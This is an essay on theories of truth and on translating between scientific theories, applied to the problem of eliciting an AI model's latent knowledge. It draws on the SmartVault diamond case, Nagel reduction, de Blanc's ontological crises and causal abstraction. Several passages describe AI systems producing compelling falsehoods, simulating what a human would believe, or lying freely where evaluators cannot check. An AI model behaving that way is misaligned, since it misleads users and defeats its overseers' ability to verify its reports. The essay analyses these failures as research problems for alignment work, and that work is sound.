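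An answer can easily be useful to the asker without being true. A false answer may comfort someone or persuade them to buy something, and Burns and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained to hold people's attention may learn to produce compelling falsehoods. James would object that this misrepresents his view, since he meant what is expedient in the long run and on the whole, and false beliefs tend to cause people trouble eventually. But a training signal can include only the consequences that developers observe. If the thief's false image stays on the screen for years and the owner never opens the vault, "the diamond is safe" will remain useful to him for as long as anyone collects ratings. Even an answer that is useful in the long run may be false, as when an engineer relies on a simplified theory that is accurate enough for designing bridges.

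John Dewey's version is less exposed to wishful thinking. In his *Logic* (1938) he preferred to speak of "warranted assertibility", the standing that a claim earns when competent inquiry supports it. Developers could reward an AI for answers backed by evidence and reasoning that stand up to examination. A comforting guess would then earn nothing, even if the user liked it. (Truth as what inquiry would settle on in the end is a further step, and it raises the question of idealised human verdicts.)

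The difficulty is deciding whose inquiry counts. A careful owner who sees the diamond on camera and no sign of a break-in is warranted in asserting that it is in the vault. The AI has evidence of the robbery, so it is warranted in denying that the diamond is there. If the developers reward what they would find warranted, they reward the false answer, but to reward what the AI's evidence warrants, they need to assess an inquiry they may not be able to follow.

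But pragmatism helps with the clay in a way the other theories discussed so far do not, because the asker's purpose can select a way of counting where ordinary usage leaves it open. Someone who wants to know how many pieces to lift out of the bag needs to count lumps that come out together as one, while someone checking that both of a potter's lumps arrived needs to count them as two even if they have stuck together. Once the purpose has selected a way of counting, the number of things depends on the clay, and usefulness should not decide that too.

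### Different standards for different subjects

Alethic pluralists, such as Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch, think that what makes a statement true may vary with its subject. A claim about a diamond might be true because it corresponds to the facts, while a claim about law might be true because it fits with statutes and precedents. Developers could apply this view by sorting questions by subject and using a suitable training signal for each kind. They already do something similar for practical reasons when they verify mathematics with proof checkers, test code by running it and rely on human judgement for essays.

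Under pluralism, training can use a strict signal wherever one is available, but some questions span more than one subject. Philosophers have long challenged pluralists with mixed statements such as "the diamond is gone and taking it was wrong". If each half is true in a different sense, it isn't clear in what sense the whole is true, or why we may infer the whole from its halves. An AI that learned a different standard for each half would need some rule for combining them.

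Sorting questions this way also relies on human categories. "How many things are in the bag?" is partly about physical objects, which we can measure, and partly about what people count as one thing, for which their usage is better evidence. An AI whose concepts differ from ours may sort questions differently, so the mismatch can arise before it tries to answer.

### Standards that institutions judge

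Evans and colleagues avoid choosing between these theories. They want rules that society could apply to AI systems, and ask what an institution could check. Their main proposal is a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators might certify a system before its release or judge complaints about it afterwards. The evaluators could be a panel of experts, a decentralised body like Wikipedia or a prediction market, or people working with other AI systems.

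In one version, the evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. A set of benchmark AI systems, trained to approximate such scores with limited resources, also scores each statement. A statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. This protects an AI from punishment for mistakes that no system of its time could have avoided.

Evans and colleagues prefer this standard to one based on honesty because it does not require anyone to determine what an AI believes, which may be especially hard in a large network of interacting systems. They compare such a network to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. They also worry that if training rewarded both honesty and a convenient falsehood, an AI might come to believe the falsehood. Checking the AI's statements against the world would catch the falsehood.

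They even have a procedure for ambiguous statements. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest by volume. The evaluators would score each interpretation separately and weight it by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. With weights w and accuracy scores a, the result is:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

If nine in ten listeners would take the statement to be about height, and it is true on that reading but false on the other, it scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Similarly, if 60 per cent of listeners would count the lumps of clay as two things and the rest would count them as one, "there are two things in the bag" scores 0.6. The score therefore depends partly on how listeners understand the statement, and evaluators can calculate it only if they can describe the possible interpretations and score each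 one.

One objection is that such a standard measures credibility instead of truth. Evaluators can only penalise statements that seem false to them, so the most efficient way to comply is to say what they will accept. In the sixteenth century, such an institution would have certified an AI that recommended bleeding for a fever and penalised one that advised against it. Developers would also face pressure to support falsehoods that nearly everyone wants to believe. And if people trusted a certified AI more, they might be easier to mislead on the questions its evaluators got wrong.

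Evans and colleagues accept much of this. They write that every mechanism "would make errors", and they consider political capture a serious threat. In reply, they propose a less demanding standard, which should prevent egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to agree. It should also allow an AI to contradict the consensus as long as it expresses suitable uncertainty. Under this standard, an AI in the sixteenth century could have said that it doubted the value of bloodletting, though most physicians disagreed. Evans and colleagues also think evaluators should treat many of their judgements as provisional and keep reviewing them.

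This is a good reply where evaluators could eventually discover their mistake. It is much weaker for latent variables that people never observe, such as whether there is a diamond behind a faked camera image, so the objection still applies in those cases. Evans and colleagues recognise that if an AI understands a topic better than its evaluators, they must either penalise claims they can't verify, which deprives users of its knowledge, or accept them, which lets it lie freely. They call for training methods that rely less on human evaluation and say that failing to find them in time would be "cause for extreme concern".

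Credibility is less of a defect in the clay case, because how people use the word "thing" helps determine what they are asking, whereas the owner's opinion about where the diamond is has no effect on where it is. A standard based on what listeners accept may therefore be a reasonable guide to what they mean, even if it is a poor guide to facts they can't see.

### What remains for the translation

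Let c be a translation map from states s of the AI's world model to the asker's answers. If the model can represent the actual state of the world, s*, then the truthful answer is c(s*). The definition of an honest answer needed a probability for a variable Y that the AI's model might not contain, and c supplies it:

P(Y = y | o) = the sum of P(s | o) over all states s for which c(s) = y

Suppose the AI gives a 60 per cent probability to a state in which only a thin bridge of clay joins the lumps, and 40 per cent to one in which they have merged across half their width. Under one map, lumps count as separate if a gentle pull would part them, which is true only in the first state. The probability that there are two things is then 60 per cent, and the honest answer is "yes". Under another map, any lumps that touch count as one thing, so the same beliefs about the clay give a probability of zero,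 and the honest answer is "no".

Labels from the world can give us evidence about s*, but choosing c also requires a decision about the words in the question. We need c to express the right-hand side of Tarski's schema in the AI's terms. We can't use consistency to choose between the two maps, because "yes" and "no" are opposites under both. A pluralist may need several maps, which must agree wherever a question spans more than one subject. Listeners' understanding and the asker's purpose can be reasons to prefer one map, but only if the choice doesn't depend on which answer would be welcome. Otherwise, someone could choose the rule for counting after seeing the clay and make either answer true.

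## How do scientists translate one theory's terms into another's?

Scientists often have to connect an old theory's terms with a new one's, and they have ways of testing the connection that don't depend on which answer they would like. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an example from cooking. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. A chemist can identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, a sour taste with H⁺ ions, and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂. Given some facts about how atoms combine, the cooks' rule then follows from chemistry.

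Philosophers call this a reduction of the cooks' rule to chemistry. Chemistry explains why the rule works, and cooks can go on talking about baking soda, though the word "reduction" may suggest that the old subject disappears.

### Connecting the terms and deriving the laws

Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his view, an old theory reduces to a new one when the old theory's laws follow logically from the new theory. If the old laws contain a word that the new theory lacks, such as "temperature", the deduction can't begin. Nagel therefore set two conditions:

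- **Connectability:** bridge laws link each missing word to terms of the new theory.
- **Derivability:** the old laws follow from the new theory together with the bridge laws and some auxiliary assumptions about the situation.

A valid deduction preserves truth, so anyone who accepts the new theory, the bridge laws and the assumptions must also accept the old laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* points out that this justifies continuing to use the old theory for predictions.

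Nagel's main example was temperature. Thermodynamics describes a gas by its pressure p, volume V and temperature T, while kinetic theory describes it as moving molecules. The University of Central Florida's *The Kinetic Theory of Gases* lists the main assumptions: the gas contains a very large number N of identical molecules, which obey Newton's laws and move at random, with no preferred direction.

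Suppose the gas is in a cube with sides of length L, and a molecule of mass m moves towards one wall at speed vₓ. When it bounces straight back, it gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. It returns after a time 2L/vₓ, so its average force on the wall is mvₓ²/L. Adding up the forces of all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure:

p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩ / V

The angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. Since no direction is special, ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average of the full speed squared. The kinetic energy E of a molecule is ½mv², so:

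pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩

This formula doesn't mention temperature. The gas law from thermodynamics does:

pV = NkT

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The two formulas agree only if:

⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT

The bridge law equates the mean translational kinetic energy of a gas molecule with 1.5 times Boltzmann's constant times the gas's temperature. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, that energy is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Substituting the bridge law into the molecular formula for pressure gives the gas law.

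We found the bridge law by assuming the gas law, but this doesn't make the derivation circular, because experiments can determine the energy ⟨E⟩ without measuring temperature. Anderson explains this in *The Reduction of Theories*, in a summary of Nagel's chapter. Physicists can, for instance, time the molecules that escape from an oven. The bridge law is therefore a factual hypothesis that could have turned out false.

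Nagel also allowed that in other contexts the same bridge law may be a convention, which physicists adopt to test kinetic theory with thermometers. He denied only that we could discover it by analysing what "temperature" means. Physicists also could not simply redefine "temperature" as molecular energy. They would still have to show that the old and new senses apply to the same things, or they would have changed the question instead of answering it.

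### Old questions about new facts

Suppose someone asks which of two flasks of gas is hotter, and an AI has data only about the atoms inside. The helium atoms in one flask have a mean kinetic energy of 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the argon atoms in the other have 7.0 × 10⁻²¹. Solving the bridge law for T gives about 300 K for the helium and 338 K for the argon, so the argon is hotter. The helium atoms still move about three times as fast because they are much lighter, so an AI that translated "hotter" as "made of faster atoms" would give the wrong answer. The laws of thermodynamics rule out that translation, because heat would flow from the argon to the helium if the flasks touched.

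Now suppose the person points to a single helium atom and asks whether it is hot. We could use the formula to convert its energy into kelvin, but the result would not behave like a temperature. HyperPhysics' *Kinetic Theory* notes that the mean energy of a gas is based on a statistical distribution called the Boltzmann distribution. At any temperature, nearly a third of the atoms have less than half the mean energy, and about one in nine have more than twice the mean. An atom's energy can change at every collision while the temperature of the gas stays the same. Because an atom with 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules could belong to a cold gas or a hot one, the question has no answer even if the AI knows everything about the atom.

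The bridge law also fails for some large collections of molecules. If the flask is on a moving train, its atoms have extra kinetic energy relative to the track, but the gas is no hotter, so the energy has to be measured relative to the gas as a whole. If someone has just let hot gas into one side of a cold flask, the molecules have a mean energy, but the flask has no single temperature yet. Goshen College's *Kinetic theory of gases* therefore assumes that the distribution of speeds no longer changes with time. The philosopher Paul Needham rejects the standard reduction because of such conditions, arguing that once the new theory includes all the necessary ones, gas temperature is not reducible to mean molecular kinetic energy.

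That objection matters more for understanding what temperature is than for answering questions about it. An AI can use the bridge law wherever its conditions hold, whether or not temperature is "nothing but" molecular energy. But the AI has to keep track of those conditions as well as the formula.

### Deriving laws that are false

Nagel's account has a problem even when both theories share their vocabulary. Galileo held that a body falling near the earth's surface has a constant acceleration. According to Newton's theory, the acceleration increases as the body approaches the earth's centre. The difference is only about 0.003 per cent over a fall of 100 metres, but the two laws contradict each other. If Newton's theory is true, Galileo's law is false and so can't be derived from it, since a valid argument can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

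Paul Feyerabend raised this objection in 1962, and Nagel replied in 1970 that approximations can be among the auxiliary assumptions. Kenneth Schaffner had already proposed a more explicit repair in 1967. On his account, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory, which must be strongly analogous to the original and usually predict more accurately. The new theory should also explain why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. For Galileo's law, with R for the earth's radius, g for the acceleration at the surface and h for the body's height, the corrected version is:

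acceleration = g × R² / (R + h)²

When h is small compared with R, this is very nearly g. So if a person who knows only Galileo's law asks how long a stone will take to fall from a tower, an AI that uses Newton's theory can give nearly the same answer as Galileo's law. If the person asks whether the acceleration is exactly constant, the answer is no, and Galileo's law is wrong on that point.

How much the correction matters depends on the case. The classical formula for momentum is mv, while the relativistic one is γmv, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, γ is about 1.005, so the classical formula is wrong by about half a per cent. At nine tenths, the classical formula gives less than half the true momentum. In this case, scientists can use the new theory to calculate how quickly the old one becomes unreliable as speed increases.

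In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a looser account, which requires, roughly, only that the new theory explain every observation the old one explained. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this account doesn't link the structures of the two theories, so it can't justify using the old one. For the same reason, if an AI correctly predicted thermometer readings, we couldn't tell from those predictions which of its internal quantities, if any, to report as the temperature.

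Feyerabend's other objection was that every scientific term, even one used to report observations, takes its meaning from the theory around it. "Temperature" would then mean one thing in thermodynamics and another in statistical mechanics, and a bridge law would only appear to connect them. However, Nagel's bridge laws require only that the two terms apply together, not that they mean the same thing. In reply to arguments like Feyerabend's, *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues that theories can be compared even if their terms don't share the meaning needed for translation, because the terms may still refer to some of the same things. For example, I can be right about which flask is hotter even if I don't mean exactly what a physicist means by "hot".

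### One kind made in many ways

Money is a harder case than temperature. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good: if debased coins are worth as much in the shops as sound ones, people spend the debased coins and hoard the others. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, asked what would happen if we tried to reduce such a law to physics. Let S₁ and S₂ be kinds of economic event, and P₁ and P₂ kinds of physical event. A reduction in the classical form needs two bridge laws and a law of physics:

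S₁ ⇄ P₁ and S₂ ⇄ P₂

P₁ → P₂

The economic law S₁ → S₂ then follows. But people make monetary exchanges with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques, and these events have nothing interesting in common physically. The best available bridge would be a long list of alternatives:

S ⇄ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Philosophers call this multiple realisation, because many physical kinds can realise the same economic kind. Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But he denied that the varied physical forms of exchange together make up a kind that physical laws describe, just as no science has laws about things transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. A bridge law would also have to cover every possible form of money, not just the forms people have used. He concluded that economics and psychology can have their own laws without reducing to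 physics in the classical way.

An AI can answer questions using a translation map that isn't a law of nature. A list that correctly sorts physical events into payments and other events is enough for questions about any event on the list. But the first payment by telephone isn't on it, and classifying that event requires knowing what made the earlier ones payments.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, raised a related problem for Fodor. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we checked millions of green samples of jade and then discovered that they were all jadeite, they would not be evidence that nephrite is green. Kim argued that pain raises the same problem if humans, reptiles and Martians have it because of quite different physical states. If the list of those states is too mixed to support scientific laws, then pain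 can't support them either, since it occurs exactly when one of those states does.

Kim's remedy was to reduce locally, with a separate bridge law for each species or type of structure:

If x belongs to species S, then x is in mental state M ⇄ x is in physical state P.

Critics asked what all pains would then have in common. Kim replied that they might share a pattern of causes and effects, or that "pain" might express a concept without picking out a single property in nature. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects Kim's argument that multiply realised kinds can't be proper scientific kinds. *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction* (Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, 2011) objects that local reductions don't preserve the scientific quality of the old theory. It suggests dividing the old theory's kinds into functional sub-types that match the physical ones.

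Temperature may be multiply realised, as Lawrence Sklar has argued. The thermal radiation in an empty oven has a temperature although it contains no molecules, so the formula ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT is a bridge law only for gases. The temperatures of gases and radiation share a role. When two systems can exchange heat, no net heat flows between them if their temperatures are equal. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating the search for whatever fills such a role as a form of reduction. An AI that knew only the formula for gases could not answer a question about the oven, but if it also knew the role, it could work out a formula for radiation.

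Kim's jade example also shows the risk of checking a map only on familiar cases, which may all be alike in a way nobody has noticed.

### How much of Nagel's account survives

Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend Nagel's account with Schaffner's correction. Scientists first add assumptions about the situation to the new theory, such as how the molecules in a gas behave. They then use bridge laws to put the result into the old theory's vocabulary, and check that it closely resembles the old theory. To prevent spurious reductions, the old theory must not follow from the added assumptions alone. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues argue that the usual objections either turn out not to be real problems or raise substantive philosophical questions without refuting the account.

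This seems right about Galileo's law, where we can calculate the size of the error. It is less reassuring when people dispute the resemblance itself, since critics complain that "strong analogy" is too vague to mark the limits of reduction. When water boils, for example, thermodynamics represents the change to steam as a discontinuity in a mathematical function. In statistical mechanics, the corresponding function is continuous for any finite number of molecules and becomes discontinuous only in the limit of infinitely many. *On the Role of Bridge Laws in Intertheoretic Relations* (2022) presents a case involving such transitions in which the bridge laws seem to help block the reduction.

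Many philosophers reply that a large finite system behaves almost exactly as the limit predicts. If so, an AI could truthfully say that the water boils at a definite temperature, unless the asker wanted to know whether the change is mathematically abrupt. Franklin (2026), in *Against Rigour*, uses two debates about reduction in physics to argue that less rigorous standards would sometimes better answer the questions that motivated the research. How exact a translation must be also depends on what someone is asking.

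### From reduction to elimination

Paul Churchland treated success in translating between theories as a matter of degree. From 1979 onwards, he compared an old theory with its "image", a set of statements in the new theory's vocabulary that parallels the old laws. When the image closely matches the old theory, scientists keep the old terms and identify them with new ones, as they did when they concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. When the match is poor, they replace the old theory and drop its terms, as they did with phlogiston and with caloric, the fluid once supposed to make things hot. Other cases, arguably including Newtonian mass, fall in between.

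One criticism of this approach is that it fails to distinguish reduction from replacement. If someone asks how hot an iron bar is, an AI can give a temperature, but if they ask how much caloric the bar contains, there is nothing to measure, because the fluid once thought to be heat doesn't exist. If cases vary continuously between these two, the degree of resemblance between the theories won't by itself determine where the AI should stop translating.

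Thomas Kuhn eventually came to think that understanding an old theory might not require translating it. In 1962, he and Feyerabend had both introduced the term "incommensurability" for the relation between successive theories. They borrowed it from mathematics, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit that measures both exactly, though we can still compare their lengths as precisely as we like. *Kuhn on Translation* (Wray, 2024) describes how, in the late 1960s and 1970s, Kuhn pictured scientists on either side of a revolution as members of different language communities who have to become translators.

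In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn later distinguished translating a language from learning one. A translator replaces the words of one language with equivalent words of another, but someone who learns a second language may understand and use a word that has no equivalent in their first. For example, historians can learn to use "phlogiston" as eighteenth-century chemists did, although modern chemistry has no term that could replace it in every sentence. Kuhn thought translation usually failed only for a small group of terms that people learn together, while most of the vocabulary kept its meaning.

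An AI might likewise become fluent in human concepts without having a formula for translating each one into its own terms. But fluency in a vocabulary doesn't guarantee having true things to say in it. A historian who has mastered phlogiston chemistry can report what a phlogiston chemist would conclude about a burning candle while thinking the conclusion false. An AI that has mastered our vocabulary could similarly report what the owner would conclude about the diamond while thinking that conclusion false.

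### What an AI could borrow from physics

Reduction gives an AI a rule for answering old questions from new facts. In the notation of translation maps, with s for a state of the molecules, the rule for temperature is:

c(s) = 2⟨E⟩ / 3k, if s is a gas of many molecules in equilibrium

Outside these conditions, this map gives no value, and an honest answer has to account for that. Suppose the AI gives a 70 per cent probability to the gas having settled and 30 per cent to its still being mixed unevenly. The probabilities of all the possible temperatures then add up to only 70 per cent, because an unevenly mixed flask has no single temperature. If the AI reported only the most probable temperature, it would hide from the asker the 30 per cent chance that no single temperature exists.

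Physics also provides a test for a proposed map. Under a good bridge law, the old laws are approximately true. We could reject "made of faster atoms" as a translation of "hotter" because it fails this test. Everyday beliefs might serve as a rough substitute for such laws. For example, people expect a diamond to stay where it is unless something moves it, so a map on which diamonds jump from place to place is probably wrong.

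But the comparison with physics fails in the cases where people most need help. The physicists who connected temperature with molecular energy understood both theories and could fit the bridge law themselves. They could also measure temperature with thermometers and determine molecular energies independently. The SmartVault's owner has no such access to the AI's model, and no instrument to detect the diamond when the camera image is faked. The derivability test also doesn't rule out a map that gives the owner's beliefs about the diamond instead of its location, because those beliefs follow the same rule that diamonds stay put unless something moves them.

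Nagel also assumed that scientists could write out both theories as explicit statements, though he called this only "an ideal demand". Neither a neural network nor everyday talk about diamonds comes in that form. If people can't write the bridge law, they have to find the translation some other way, perhaps by training a system to learn it.

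## Can the translation from an AI's model be computed?

Several researchers have tried to define exactly what makes a translation map good, hoping that a computer could search for one. Most of their proposals require that changing something in the AI's model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change.

### Two models of one world

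Paul Christiano worked out a simple version of the problem before he co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*. He gives the human a world model with four parts:

W = (S, P, Ω, O)

S is a set of trajectories. Each trajectory is a complete history of events, such as which objects exist and how they move. P gives every trajectory a probability, so it contains the human's beliefs about how things usually start out and how they change. Ω is the set of possible observations, for instance all the videos a camera could record, and O specifies which observation each trajectory would produce. The AI's model has the same form, with primes on the parts that may differ:

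W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′)

Ω has no prime because the AI and the human receive the same observations. They may disagree about everything that lies behind them.

Language belongs to the human's side. A function called Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over the human's trajectories, and gives a reply in ordinary words. It can't take the AI's trajectories, so the translation map c has to turn each trajectory s′ in S′ into one in S. If the observation is ω, the answer that developers want is:

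IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The innermost part is the AI's own inference, which gives the probability of each trajectory s′ among those that would have produced ω. The map c translates these probabilities into human terms, and Answer turns the result into words.

Suppose someone films a garden and asks how many trees are in it. The video ω shows one oak, and some branches moving behind a shed. The AI's model describes plants by their stems, tissues and heights, and has no variable for trees. Before the video, it gave a 3 per cent probability to a history with a tall plant with a single woody stem behind the shed, 1 per cent to one with a plant with many thin stems there, and 96 per cent to one with nothing there. Only the first two histories would produce moving branches, so their probabilities rise to 75 and 25 per cent. The map c translates the single-stemmed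 plant as a tree and the many-stemmed plant as a bush. Answer therefore receives a 75 per cent probability of two trees and 25 per cent of one, and the reply might be "probably two".

This is the honest answer as defined earlier, with c connecting the AI's variables to the asker's. The AI needed human concepts only at the last step, where c determines what counts as a tree. Christiano doesn't think human minds work like W, but he expects the same difficulty in more realistic settings. He also assumes that the human's model is rich enough for a correct map to exist.

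Training c on questions whose answers people can check isn't enough, because a human simulator could give the same answers. Developers therefore need some further condition that c meets and a human simulator does not.

### Making a change before or after translating

Christiano considered a condition about changes to the world. Let t be a change that people can describe in ordinary language, such as "suppose the camera turned slightly to the left". Let f(t, s) be what the human's trajectory s becomes after the change, and let f′(t, s′) be the same for the AI's trajectory s′. The condition is:

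c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

We can make a change in the AI's model and then translate the result, or translate first and then make the change in the human's model. If both orders always give the same result, mathematicians say that the translation map commutes with the changes.

This test could expose a bad map. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond from the SmartVault and hung a photograph of it in front of the camera. A bad map translates this state as "the diamond is on its pedestal", because a human would infer that from the image. If we turn the camera slightly in the AI's model before translating, the edge of the photograph comes into view, and the bad map, which still follows the image, gives "there is a photograph in front of the camera". But if we translate first, we start with a diamond on a pedestal, and turning the camera only shows it from another angle. The two results differ,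 so the bad map fails the test. A map that included the photograph in its translation from the start would pass.

Christiano found this idea appealing but could not turn it into an algorithm. People know what f does because they can describe the effect of turning a camera in their own terms. But f′ acts on the AI's trajectories, and nobody knows which of these differ only in the camera's angle. Developers could identify them using what a human would infer from each trajectory's observations, but that brings back the bad map they were trying to exclude. If they learn f′ and c together, f′ can adapt to almost any c, so the equation rules out little. They could also assume that a small change in the world alters only a few bits of the AI's trajectory, but Christiano considered such assumptions very brittle.

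### The corridor with an extra place

An older proposal avoids this difficulty by assuming that both models describe the effects of the same actions. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has a goal stated in one ontology and then adopts a better ontology in which the goal has no clear meaning. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms, and the agent might then learn a quantum theory that makes no reference to atoms. De Blanc proposes translating the new states into the old ones and then applying the old goal. The same translation could also be used to answer questions.

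His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent chooses an action x, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action x. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

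The map φ is stochastic, so it can send one new state to a mixture of several old states. A second map, here written ψ, takes old states to new ones. De Blanc wants the pair to be as close as possible to an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves all the structure. The agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, making the prediction there and translating back. It should also be able to make predictions in the old model by going through the new one, and it should expect the same sensor readings from matching states.

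De Blanc measures how far the maps fall short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true probability distribution p with an approximation q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero when the two distributions are the same. If p makes an outcome certain and q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit, and if q gives it one quarter, it is 2 bits. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the φ and ψ that minimise:

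Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description because the ones in his printed formula multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. The sums over actions are a relaxed form of the commuting condition. De Blanc can calculate them because both models include the effects of "move left" and "move right".

In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it steps against an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

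No map can fit perfectly. The new left end has to match the old left end, because the agent sees the left end only there. The places one, two and three steps to the right should then match the old second place, third place and right end. But three steps to the right in the longer corridor is the fourth of five places, where the agent sees neither end.

De Blanc searched for the best approximate map by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the total. After ten runs, his best φ was:

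| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new ends map to the old ends, so the agent should still go to the right end. The new middle place splits almost equally between the old second and third places.

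Suppose a person who still believes in four places asks the agent, "Are you in the second place?" If the agent is in the new second place, the map gives "yes", and if it is in the fourth place or at either end, the map gives "no". If it is in the middle, the map gives 0.503 to the second place and 0.496 to the third. On the definition used so far, an honest answer states the most probable value, so the agent should say "yes". But the corridor is symmetric, so the mirror image of de Blanc's map has the same score. For the middle, the mirrored map gives 0.503 to the third place, so the honest answer is "no". The agent's answer would therefore depend on the random numbers that started the search.

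The figure 0.503 also looks like a probability that the agent is in the second place, although the agent knows exactly where it is. An agent that didn't know whether it was in the new second place or the new fourth place would report almost the same figures, so a person who heard "about 50 per cent" could not tell whether the agent lacked information or the question didn't fit the corridor. The old second place was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits the second place and the second fits the middle one. The agent would tell the person more by saying that there are five places and it is in the middle one.

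The maps also predict movement poorly near the middle. In the new model, an agent that steps right from the second place arrives in the middle. De Blanc's maps translate its starting point as the second place in the old model. A step right from there leads to the old third place, which translates back as a 28 per cent chance of the middle and a 72 per cent chance of the fourth place. The middle place itself, translated into the old model and back, returns as the middle only 28 per cent of the time, although de Blanc observes that this round trip nearly recovers the original state, as it does at the ends.

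De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and admits that it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. It also requires both models to have the same actions and sensor readings. This is reasonable for one agent that revises its own model, but an AI and its user may have very different sensors, like the drone whose LiDAR readings meant nothing to its operator. Even shared readings can favour the wrong translation. The photograph in the SmartVault produces the same camera image as the diamond, so the sensor terms favour translating "photograph" as "diamond". Only the action terms could outweigh this, and only if both models include an action, such as opening the vault, that has different results for the photograph and the diamond.

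### Faithful summaries of causes

The theory of causal abstraction applies a similar requirement to causal models, which specify what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. Setting a variable in this way is an intervention. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when a model with a few variables is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. Let τ be a function that turns low-level states into high-level ones. Every permitted low-level intervention i needs a matching high-level intervention i* such that:

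τ(the result of i in the low-level model) = the result of i* in the high-level model

A faithful summary of a detailed model must predict the same result of an intervention as the detailed model, or the same probability distribution if the result is uncertain. For example, to predict what happens when we heat a gas, we could change the motions of all the molecules and then compute the temperature and pressure, or we could raise the temperature in a model that contains only temperature and pressure. If the second model is a faithful summary, we get the same answer either way. If we can add one intervention to another in the detailed model, we must also be able to do so in the summary.

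Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol to illustrate a failure. Researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments gave conflicting results. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that adds LDL and one that adds the same amount of HDL change the total equally but have opposite effects on the risk, so no single intervention on the total matches both diets.

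If someone asks an AI how much cholesterol is in a patient's blood, the AI can add up the two kinds, LDL and HDL, and give a truthful answer. If they ask whether raising total cholesterol causes heart disease, the AI can't answer "yes" or "no" without knowing which kind they mean to raise. So how well the word translates depends on the question. Rubenstein and colleagues argue that causal statements about high-level variables are meaningful only if those variables faithfully summarize the low-level ones. They also prove that averages do this in some linear models, provided that every low-level cause has the same total effect on the outcomes, a condition that LDL and HDL don't meet.

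A summary's faithfulness also depends on which interventions we consider. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) describes an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level and by its energy at the high level. The summary works only if nobody intervenes on the mass. Doubling the mass changes the energy by an amount that depends on the object's height and velocity, so it doesn't correspond to setting the energy to a particular value.

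Exact agreement is rare in practice. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) therefore defines an abstraction error, which measures how much the result of intervening and then summarising differs from the result of summarising and then intervening. An error of zero means the summary is faithful.

### Testing a summary of a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this theory to say when a simple, understandable algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a neural network. They point out that researchers can measure and change every low-level variable of a network exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. In this sense, researchers have the way of making changes in the AI's model that Christiano lacked.

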